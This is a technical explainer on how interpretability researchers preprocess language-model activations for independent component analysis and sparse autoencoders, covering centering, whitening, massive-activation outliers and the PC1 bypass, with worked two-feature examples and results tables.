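# Preprocessing neural network activations for independent component analysis and sparse dictionary learning

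## What ICA and sparse dictionaries look for in activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse dictionary learning split data vectors into simpler parts. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, apply both methods to a network's activations. An activation is the vector x of d numbers that a network holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or, in a vision model, for one image patch. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. Most work on language models uses the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output.

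A single number in an activation vector rarely means much to a human reader. ICA and sparse dictionary learning look for directions in the d-dimensional space and give every token a score along each direction. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something recognisable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a direction that responds only to apostrophes, and *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes one that responds to the way people write about video games.

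Analysts usually preprocess activations before running ICA or sparse dictionary learning. They may drop some tokens, subtract the average activation, rescale the data, and whiten it, which means stretching it until every direction has the same variance. Each step discards information and changes which directions the method can find. Understanding these effects requires some idea of what the two methods look for and what raw activations look like.

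### The linear model and superposition

Both methods rest on the same picture of how an activation comes about:

x = As + noise

Here A is a matrix with d rows and m columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. A feature is a property of the input (say, that the text is in French) that the network represents by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation. The vector s holds the m multiples, or strengths, for the current token, and most of them are zero. The analyst sees only x, for a very large number of tokens, and has to work out both A and s. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) adds a constant vector to this model for the part that all activations share.

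Doubling a column of A and halving the matching strength on every token leaves x unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the length of a feature direction. Every method therefore needs a convention for it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two versions of the claim that networks represent concepts as linear directions. The strong version holds that linear directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak version that this is true only of some concepts. The weak version has decent support. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in a targeted way. The strong version has several counterexamples, including features that span several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues call the linear picture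 a useful approximation. Neither ICA nor dictionary learning will return a concept as one clean direction if the network represents it non-linearly.

The superposition hypothesis holds that the number of features, m, is much larger than the number of dimensions, d. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network could use those to represent the extra features. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the extra features justify this interference only when features are sparse. Sparsity means that few features are active on any one token, which keeps the interference small.

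The usual evidence for superposition is that single neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A network with more features than neurons would have to produce neurons like that. But Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, so finding them does not establish superposition. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, though most sparse dictionary work assumes it.

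### Independent component analysis

ICA also assumes that the strengths in s are statistically independent, that at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution, and that there are no more than d of them. When all of this holds and noise is negligible, ICA can provably recover the feature directions.

Liu and Han use a typical procedure on language models. They center the activations, whiten them, and then search for the rotation of the whitened data whose coordinates look least Gaussian. The search can't rely on variances or correlations, because rotating whitened data doesn't change them. Non-Gaussianity works because a sum of independent quantities looks more Gaussian than the quantities do by themselves, a fact related to the central limit theorem. A direction that blends two features therefore gives more Gaussian scores than a direction that isolates one of them. ICA cannot separate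 features whose strengths are Gaussian, because their whitened distribution is the same after any rotation.

One common measure of the departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For scores y with mean ȳ it is

excess kurtosis = mean of (y − ȳ)⁴ / [mean of (y − ȳ)²]² − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a Gaussian. The value is large and positive when scores are close to their mean on most tokens and far from it on a few, as one would expect for a selective feature. A feature that is on for one token in ten, always at the same strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 5.1. The sum of two independent features of this kind, in equal parts, has an excess kurtosis of about 2.6. Increasing kurtosis therefore leads from the blend back to the separate features. Liu and Han search with log cosh instead, which grows far more slowly than a fourth power and so gives less weight to extreme scores.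 They then use kurtosis to check what they have found.

Even under ideal conditions, ICA does not determine the order, sign or scale of the components. Scale is undetermined for the reason given above, and the standard convention is to fix the variance of each component's scores at one. A component is therefore a signed direction with a score on each token. Positive and negative scores can mean different things, so Liu and Han label the two sides of a component separately. They also keep two vectors for each component. The inner product of the read vector with the prepared activation gives the score, and the write vector is added to that activation when the score rises by one. The two vectors point in the same direction only in special cases.

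The harder limits on ICA are the number of components it can return and its assumption that they are independent. A rotation of d-dimensional space has d axes, so ICA returns at most d components. If superposition is real and m is many times d, most features cannot have their own component. Barez and colleagues add that features may not be independent. For example, a feature for Python code and a feature for indented lines would surely tend to fire together. ICA can still be useful in practice despite these limits. Early comparisons mostly favoured sparse dictionaries, but Liu and Han argue that unsuitable implementations had held ICA back.

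### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning drops ICA's independence assumption and its limit of d components, and assumes sparsity instead. It looks for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that any given activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. When there are more directions than activation dimensions, their strengths normally can't be recovered from the activation, because infinitely many solutions fit. Recovery becomes possible if nearly all the strengths are known to be zero.

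Finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard even when the dictionary is known, so classical algorithms run an approximate search for each data vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a one-layer neural network to estimate the strength of every dictionary element in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it scales, and they trained on 8 billion activations. They were also concerned that a more powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

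The basic SAE, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a bias b_pre from the activation, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a second bias b_enc, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, the SAE's counterpart of a component. A latent has a row of encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and a column of W_dec, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Because z is never negative, an SAE needs two latents where ICA could use the positive and negative values of one component. The decoder adds b_pre back, so the SAE can in principle learn to center its own input. An SAE can have far more latents than the activation has dimensions.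 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 512-dimensional activations, and Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Training needs some pressure towards sparsity. The natural quantity to push down is L0, the number of active latents on a token. But L0 changes only in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The original SAEs penalise L1, the sum of the absolute values in z, and minimise

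‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where λ sets the price of activity. The substitution has side effects. Suppose that one latent, with a decoder direction of length one, points exactly along a feature that is present at strength s. The loss is then (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. Every strength comes out too small by the same amount, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. L1 also invites a cheat. The SAE could make all its activations tiny and its decoder columns correspondingly long, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. SAE training normally holds each decoder column at length one to prevent this, and that convention also settles the question of scale.

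TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, drop the penalty and minimise only the reconstruction error. They keep the k largest latents on each token and set the others to zero. This lets the analyst choose L0 directly and removes the shrinkage. Two common variants are BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch so that some tokens get more latents than others, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

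The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that always outputs the mean activation. Another problem is dead latents, which never or almost never activate and receive no gradient to improve them. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

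SAEs lack ICA's guarantee of a unique solution, and training runs that differ only in their random initialization can yield rather different dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared such runs and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the other run. In five of their language models, only 47 to 63% of latents met this fairly lenient standard.

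The two methods also treat variance differently. ICA equalises variance across directions before it searches for components. The SAE's loss is a sum of squared errors, so accurately reconstructing a direction with a hundred times the variance of another reduces the loss a hundred times as much. This difference would hardly matter on data with similar variance in all directions.

### What raw activations look like

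In many networks, activations have a large mean, most of their variance lies along very few directions, and their norms vary greatly from token to token.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the size of the mean relative to the variation around it with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the mean activation and σ is the vector of each coordinate's standard deviation. They normalise each token's activation before computing γ so that differences in vector length don't distort the comparison. γ is below 1 for GPT-2 but about 15 for the protein structure model AlphaFold3, whose constant mean is therefore much larger than the variation that carries information about the input.

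The covariance matrix of the activations describes their variance. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Delisle and Tan computed these for the middle layers of ten language models. The first principal component accounts for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97.0% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They attribute this to massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, so the first component's high variance is not evidence that it represents the model's most important concept.

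Scaling all activations to the same length helps, but only up to a point. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled each activation to length one in six language models with d around 5,000, and 30 principal components still accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance. The paper used a narrow set of prompts, in which the model learns a task from examples in its context, so ordinary text might give a flatter spectrum.

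*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) gives a good reason not to study only the few directions with the most variance. It measures how concentrated the variance is with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 when one direction carries all the variance and d when all d directions share it equally. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the ratio is 1.4, but keeping only the top 32 principal directions of that layer raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 29.3 to 269. The model evidently relies on directions with very little variance, and a method that minimizes squared error gives little weight to those directions.

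Liu and Han report that some tokens in residual streams have exceptionally long activation vectors, which make ICA slow or unstable unless they are preprocessed first. Simon and colleagues find that differences in scale between tokens are largest in vision transformers.

### The preprocessing steps

The remedies below are in the natural order to consider them, though few analysts apply them all.

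| Step | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Choose tokens | keep x only for tokens in a chosen set | Stops a few extreme tokens from dominating every later calculation |
| Center | x − μ, with μ the mean over the chosen tokens | Removes the part that all activations share |
| Scale | cx (whole dataset), xⱼ/σⱼ (each coordinate) or x/‖x‖ (each token) | Brings datasets, coordinates or tokens to a common size |
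| Whiten | W(x − μ), with W = D^(−1/2)Eᵀ | Gives every direction variance one and removes correlations |
| Reduce dimension | use only the r rows of W with the largest eigenvalues | Drops low-variance directions, which may be mostly noise |

In the whitening formula, the columns of E are the principal components and D is the diagonal matrix of their variances. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, use this form and add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by almost zero in directions with very little variance. Whitening is a standard step in ICA but optional for SAEs, and Sarawatula and Klindt note that recent SAE work has mostly left it out.

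The three scaling formulas have different effects. Multiplying the whole dataset by one constant c, usually chosen to fix the average length, preserves its shape. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the angles between directions. Dividing each activation by its own length, called per-token normalisation, discards the length. Some papers call this row normalisation because they store one activation per row.

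Real pipelines also reorder the steps. Liu and Han normalise each token first and then center, which leaves a mean of exactly zero but vectors of unequal length. The reverse order would leave vectors of equal length but generally a nonzero mean. Pipelines also differ in which mean they subtract. Instead of subtracting μ, which is one vector for the whole dataset, Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own d coordinates, a single number that differs from token to token, and then scale the result to length one.

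### A two-feature example

A case with two dimensions and two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the feature directions be

a₁ = (5, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Each feature is on with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and has strength 1 when on. There is no noise. Only four activations can then occur: (0, 0) on 81% of tokens, (5, 0) on 9%, (0.6, 0.8) on 9%, and (5.6, 0.8) on the remaining 1%, where both features are on.

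The first direction has length 5 and the second has length 1. Their cosine is 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, so they overlap a good deal. The mean activation is 0.1 × (a₁ + a₂) = (0.56, 0.08). An on-off variable with probability 0.1 has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and since the two features are independent, the covariance matrix is

0.09 × (a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ) = 0.09 × [[25.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

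The first principal component holds 97.6% of the variance because one feature direction is much longer than the other. The figure for GPT-2 is similar, but massive activations cause it. Both features are equally common and equally informative about the input, though the second contributes much less variance. With independent feature strengths, no noise and as many dimensions as features, the example meets every assumption of ICA. The correct directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), in either order and, for ICA, with either sign.

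## Outlier tokens and the choice of data

Preprocessing starts with the choice of tokens, because the mean, the overall scale and the covariance matrix are all averages over the tokens the analyst keeps. Variance depends on squared distances, so very long activations affect it far more than ordinary ones. Suppose one token in 1,000 has an activation of length 100 and the other 999 have length 1. The long activation adds 100² = 10,000 to the summed squared length and the others add 999, so that one token accounts for 10,000/10,999, or about 91%, of the total. If the long activations all point in roughly the same direction, that direction becomes the first principal component (PC1), and subtracting the mean barely changes this.

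In the two-feature example, giving one token in 1,000 the activation (0, 100) and leaving the others unchanged distorts the mean, PC1 and the whitening. The second coordinate of the mean more than doubles, from 0.08 to 0.18. PC1 turns from almost exactly (1, 0) to almost exactly (0, 1), with 81% of the variance. Whitening now divides the second coordinate by 3.17 instead of roughly 0.24, so the part of a₂ that distinguishes it from a₁ becomes about thirteen times smaller than it was without the outliers.

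ICA does even worse. It can find only two components in two dimensions, and one of them captures the outliers, because a quantity that is on for one token in 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 995, compared with 5.1 for each of the two real features. The other component mixes the two real features, with a score proportional to 5s₁ + 0.6s₂.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Real transformers contain outliers of this kind. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a coordinate's value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at that layer. They found such values in many language models, in coordinates that are fixed for each model.

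| Model | Two largest values (ignoring sign) | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | First token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" |

In GPT-2, as in LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token. Some activations in LLaMA2-70B exceed 15,000. Massive activations are very rare. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations, and at most four of them are massive.

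The choice of layer also matters, because the outliers are usually at full strength in the middle layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early blocks write the massive values into the residual stream, which carries them forward until a few late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately, the massive values appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62. Delisle and Tan measured the effect on PC1 in Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model. PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 93% after layer 3, 45% after layer 10 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stays near 4 or 5% throughout.

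The outliers could be just as long and do less harm if they pointed in many directions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why they don't. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block that creates them has, at each affected coordinate k, an output of roughly

λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the block's normalised input, λₖ is a large constant, and the direction s is nearly the same for every affected coordinate. The coordinates share the factor (s · h)², so they grow together in almost fixed ratios, and the resulting activations lie close to a single line. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the massive values emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input. Once its value is extreme enough, the massive values appear.

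The affected tokens are usually also attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. A transformer computes the attention from one token to another by comparing the first token's query vector with the second token's key vector. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that queries tend to have a positive cosine similarity with the keys of tokens with massive activations and a negative one with other keys, so the tokens with massive activations receive most of the attention.

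Vision transformers also have massive activations, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at different patches in different images, so there is no fixed position to leave out. In the vision model DINOv2-base, Delisle and Tan measured a longest patch activation 57 times the median length, and the first principal component accounted for 96% of the variance.

### How outliers mislead SAE training and evaluation

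Delisle and Tan give the most detailed account of what these outliers do to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, using middle-layer activations for five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into passages of at most 128 tokens and subtracted the mean activation. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions and allowed 64 active latents per token. Training took 20,000 steps, usually with five random seeds per model.

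The distortion of FVU follows from its definition. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

where FVU_rest measures only the error outside PC1. The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is about (1 − w₁) times the error in all the other directions. For GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.968. The standard SAE has a total FVU of 0.0043, which looks almost perfect, but outside PC1 its FVU is 0.137. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the two figures are 0.0004 and 0.323. A reader who sees only the total would never guess that the SAE misses a third of the variance outside one direction.

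Another way to remove the outliers is to evaluate only on ordinary tokens, which Delisle and Tan define as those within ten times the median distance from the mean. GPT-2's FVU is then 0.094, or 0.136 if PC1 is also left out. The 0.094 is still misleadingly low, apparently because the mean is computed over all tokens. The outliers shift the mean along PC1, so every ordinary token has a similar offset from it, which the SAE can reconstruct with its bias alone. If 1.4% of tokens are outliers, as in GPT-2, this offset should account for about 30% of the ordinary tokens' squared distance from the mean, which is consistent with 0.094 being about 30% below 0.136. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same effect lowers the FVU from 0.278 without PC1 to 0.0135 with it.

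Outliers also change which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. Important latents should reappear from one training run to the next. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 reappeared, compared with 46.6% of all latents. But in Gemma-2-9B, the model with the weakest PC1, 92% of the top 50 reappeared, and 58% of all latents did.

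The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector perpendicular to it. The two decoder directions

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

add up to 2 cos θ · v. The parts along u cancel, so the pair can reproduce PC1 exactly for any choice of u and any θ below 90 degrees. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one latent that points along v. Each run settles on its own set of oblique latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Setting one tile to zero leaves its partner's u part uncancelled. This pushes the activation in a direction where it has no business going, and the model's loss jumps.

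An L1 penalty should favour the aligned latent, because oblique latents need a larger total strength to produce the same vector. Adding this penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. SAEs trained with the older objective, ReLU and L1 without TopK, reached 95 to 100% in every model tested. But the penalty needs careful tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with the same nominal weight, only 53 latents survived and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

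### Bypassing the first principal component

Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to subtract each centered activation's projection onto PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the projection back to the SAE's output. The language model still receives the outlier signal, but the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct it.

In the models where important latents had been unusually unstable, bypass raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the loss added by replacing the language model's activations with SAE reconstructions, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats per token in Qwen-2.5-7B but only from 0.081 to 0.074 in GPT-2. One reason for the gain is that, on outlier tokens in the three models checked, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none to describe anything else.

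Bypass stores one extra number per token. To control for any advantage this gave, Delisle and Tan repeated the training with 63 latents plus the PC1 value. This kept 99.4% of the reconstruction gain on Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80% on three other models, where the original gain was small.

The other benefits of bypass are inconsistent. In one test, a language model described the top latents and another used the descriptions to predict where each latent would activate. Bypass improved these predictions for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5-7B but worsened them for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of text classifiers built on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average. The share of all latents that reappeared stayed between 44 and 68%, so bypass fixes the top of the ranking but does little to reduce the general instability of SAEs.

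### Bypass compared with normalisation, filtering and whitening

Delisle and Tan compared bypass with several other treatments on four models, with three seeds each. Unit-norm preprocessing scales each token's centered activation to unit norm. Coordinate normalisation first subtracts each activation's average coordinate, as Gao and colleagues do. Both treatments save what they remove and restore it afterwards. Norm filtering drops activations above the ten-times-median cutoff, but only during training. The table gives the results for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B after undoing each treatment. The last column is the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations. The bypass rows use 63 latents plus PC1.

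| Model and treatment | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | FVU, ordinary tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 0.094 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2, bypass | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 0.093 | 4.116 |
| GPT-2, unit norm | 0.0044 | 0.138 | – | 4.129 |
| GPT-2, coordinate normalisation | 0.0044 | 0.138 | – | 4.129 |
| GPT-2, norm filtering | 3.53 | 76.9 | 0.093 | 5.320 |
| GPT-2, whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 0.107 | 4.136 |
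| Qwen-2.5-7B, standard | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 0.0135 | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass | 0.0002 | 0.202 | 0.0115 | 2.465 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, coordinate normalisation | 0.0006 | 0.474 | – | 2.656 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, norm filtering | 0.315 | 253 | 0.0167 | 2.866 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 0.0114 | 2.465 |

Whitening has the lowest error outside PC1 for Qwen-2.5-7B and ties with bypass for the lowest loss, but total FVU would rank it as the second-worst treatment, with 2.4 times the standard error. Its extra error lies along PC1, where the variance is so large that a small relative error outweighs the error in all other directions.

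When whitening, Delisle and Tan add a constant equal to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to the variance of every direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this constant is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so whitening greatly shrinks PC1 and leaves most other directions close to their original proportions. This is closer to a soft bypass than to full whitening, which makes the tie with bypass less surprising. The tie is therefore weak evidence about how whitening performs on data without outliers.

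Delisle and Tan tried unit-norm preprocessing only on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and it helped on neither. Coordinate normalisation increased the error outside PC1 by nearly half on Qwen-2.5-7B but helped a little on Gemma-2-2B. Normalisation makes FVU a more informative score, though. For a GPT-2 SAE that OpenAI released, FVU outside PC1 is 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times the total after normalisation.

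The errors for norm filtering are enormous because the SAE was tested on tokens unlike any in its training data. On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAE does as well as any other in GPT-2 but worse than the standard SAE in Qwen-2.5-7B. This is probably because the filter removed the outliers while the mean still included them. It is therefore better to recompute the mean after filtering.

### Ways to handle outliers and what they lose

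The simplest option is to drop the first token of every text. Whether this is enough depends on the model, as Delisle and Tan found when they recomputed PC1's share of the variance for different sets of tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
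| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Special tokens are markers that the tokenizer inserts, for example at the start of a text. The effect of dropping the first token depends partly on how the analyst runs the model. In Llama-3.1-8B without the start marker, dropping the first token reduces the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance only from 98.2% to 91.3%, presumably because other tokens become outliers instead. Passage length also matters because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of long passages. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 88% of the variance in 128-token passages and 33% in 2,049-token ones.

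*Gemma Scope* (2024) trains a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models on all tokens except start markers, end markers and padding. Excluding the start marker loses little information where its activation contains only the outlier. The resulting SAEs do not validly describe the excluded tokens, so an analyst who replaces the model's activations with SAE reconstructions should keep the original activations at those positions.

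Filtering by length works even when the outliers' positions vary. Delisle and Tan tested it on Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs whose developers had removed very long activations from the training data without publishing the cutoff. At layers 7 and 18, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8% of tokens. At layer 30, the largest cutoff removed none, so a rule that works at one layer can fail at another. Leaving the outliers in can also make a poor fit look good. For one SAE at layer 18, the total FVU is lower, and so better, with the outliers (0.225) than without them (0.329), but with them its FVU outside PC1 is 20.8, far worse than always guessing the mean.

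Clipping keeps every token but shortens any activation longer than a cutoff. In the opening example, capping activations at ten times the ordinary length would cut the long token's share of the summed squares from 91% to about 9%. A shortened activation keeps its direction but no longer has the length the model uses. Capping individual coordinates is riskier because it also changes the direction.

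Robust estimation keeps all the tokens but reduces the influence of outliers on the statistics. In the opening example, the median length is 1, whereas the root-mean-square length is 3.3. An analyst can similarly replace the mean with the geometric median, or give distant tokens less weight when estimating the covariance. This protects centering, scaling and whitening, but does not reduce the outliers' squared error in SAE training. Robust methods also reduce the influence of any small, distant group of tokens, which might be a rare language or a kind of code that the analyst wants to find.

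Bypass keeps all tokens, but the dictionary loses the PC1 direction. Bypass also removes PC1 from ordinary tokens, so a real feature that overlaps with it loses part of its vector. In DINOv2-base, bypass barely improved reconstruction, and the share of latents that reappeared across runs fell from 29% to 17%. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving it unchanged and excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 1 to 4% of live latents, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 reappear across runs.

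### Outliers that the model needs

One objection to leaving out the outliers is that the model depends on them, so a description without them is unfaithful. Sun, Chen and colleagues have strong evidence of this dependence. When they set the four massive values in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where those values first appear, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37% and its perplexity became infinite. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm.

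The same experiment suggests an answer to the objection, because setting the massive values to their averages over 100 texts left accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary with the input, much like a bias term. A faithful account can therefore record them as constants, and a dictionary meant to describe how texts differ doesn't need dozens of latents for them.

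How well a constant works depends on knowing which tokens carry it. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value in Llama-3.1-8B with the average over all tokens, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for the token's position brought it back to 2.60. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss with the position average was still 4.44, against 2.58 for the intact model. Outliers in that model also occur after the first token, so position alone doesn't identify them. Deleting the direction is a mistake in either model. Bypass carries the exact value for every token, so it doesn't require identifying the outliers.

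Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that a transformer doesn't need massive activations in principle. They changed the normalisation before training and obtained models without massive activations that predicted text equally well. Existing models learned to depend on these activations, though, so the result doesn't justify ignoring them there.

Discarding every strong or frequently active direction along with the outliers will lose real features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, where many form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Some of these latents reconstruct the leading principal components, while others track a token's position in the sentence or the model's uncertainty about the next word. When the researchers removed the subspace of the dense latents and trained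 a new SAE, few dense latents formed, which suggests that they reflect something in the residual stream rather than a quirk of training. Removing more than PC1 also has little benefit in Pythia-160M, where the share of the top 50 that reappeared was 86% with one principal component removed and 84% with fifty.

### Signs that outliers dominate a fit

Using only the activations, the analyst can compare the largest norm with the median, then recompute PC1 without the first tokens and without the 1% of activations with the largest norms. If PC1's share of the variance drops sharply, a few tokens accounted for much of it. The analyst can also check which coordinates make up PC1, since massive activations concentrate it in two or three. The outliers form a separate group if very different norm cutoffs, such as 5 and 20 times the median, remove the same tokens.

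For a trained SAE, the most useful check is to compute FVU with and without PC1. A ratio near 1 between the two is reassuring. A ratio of 30, as in GPT-2, means that the total FVU barely reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the other directions. Another warning sign is a small set of tokens on which nearly all active latents point partly along PC1. If the most important latents reappear in a second training run less often than randomly chosen ones, they are probably tiles.

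In ICA, outliers tend to produce a component with extreme excess kurtosis, close to 1/p if a fraction p of the tokens are outliers. A rare but legitimate feature would also produce high kurtosis, but the tokens with the highest scores are usually enough to tell the two apart. If they are nearly all first tokens, line breaks and full stops from unrelated texts, the component corresponds to the attention sinks.

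## Centering: subtracting the mean activation

Many networks add a constant offset vector to every activation. Subtracting the mean activation μ removes this offset, which remains even after we drop outlier tokens.

Without this step, an analysis measures distances from the origin instead of from the average activation. In place of the covariance matrix Σ, it uses the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ over tokens:

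average of xxᵀ = Σ + μμᵀ

The extra term adds (u · μ)² to the apparent variance along any unit vector u, which is largest when u is parallel to μ. When μ is large, the leading direction of the uncentered data is close to the direction of μ.

Suppose the network in the two-feature example adds the constant (0, 10) to every activation. The features and their strengths haven't changed, but the leading direction of the uncentered data now lies within about a tenth of a degree of the mean. This direction accounts for 98% of the total squared length but contains almost no information about either feature. Subtracting the new mean, (0.56, 10.08), restores the original covariance matrix exactly.

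The mean accounts for γ²/(1 + γ²) of the activations' mean squared length, where γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ is the ratio that Simon and colleagues use. This share is half at γ = 1 and 99.6% at γ = 15, which is AlphaFold3's approximate γ. A large mean can also distort FVU if an analyst divides the error by the activations' mean squared length instead of their variance. At γ = 15, an SAE that always outputs the mean would then get an FVU of 0.004 instead of 1.

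### Centering in ICA

ICA implementations such as FastICA, the standard algorithm that Liu and Han use, center the data explicitly. This doesn't change the directions that ICA estimates. If x = As, then x − μ = A(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average of s. *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that centering the data therefore centers only the strengths s and leaves A unchanged.

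ICA searches only over perpendicular axes, because whitening with the covariance matrix makes the directions of independent features perpendicular. Without centering, whitening would use the second-moment matrix, which doesn't make them perpendicular. Two independent on-off features that are each on for 10% of tokens would end up about 96 degrees apart, and two that are each on for 90% would end up about 154 degrees apart, so no rotation could align the axes with both features in either pair.

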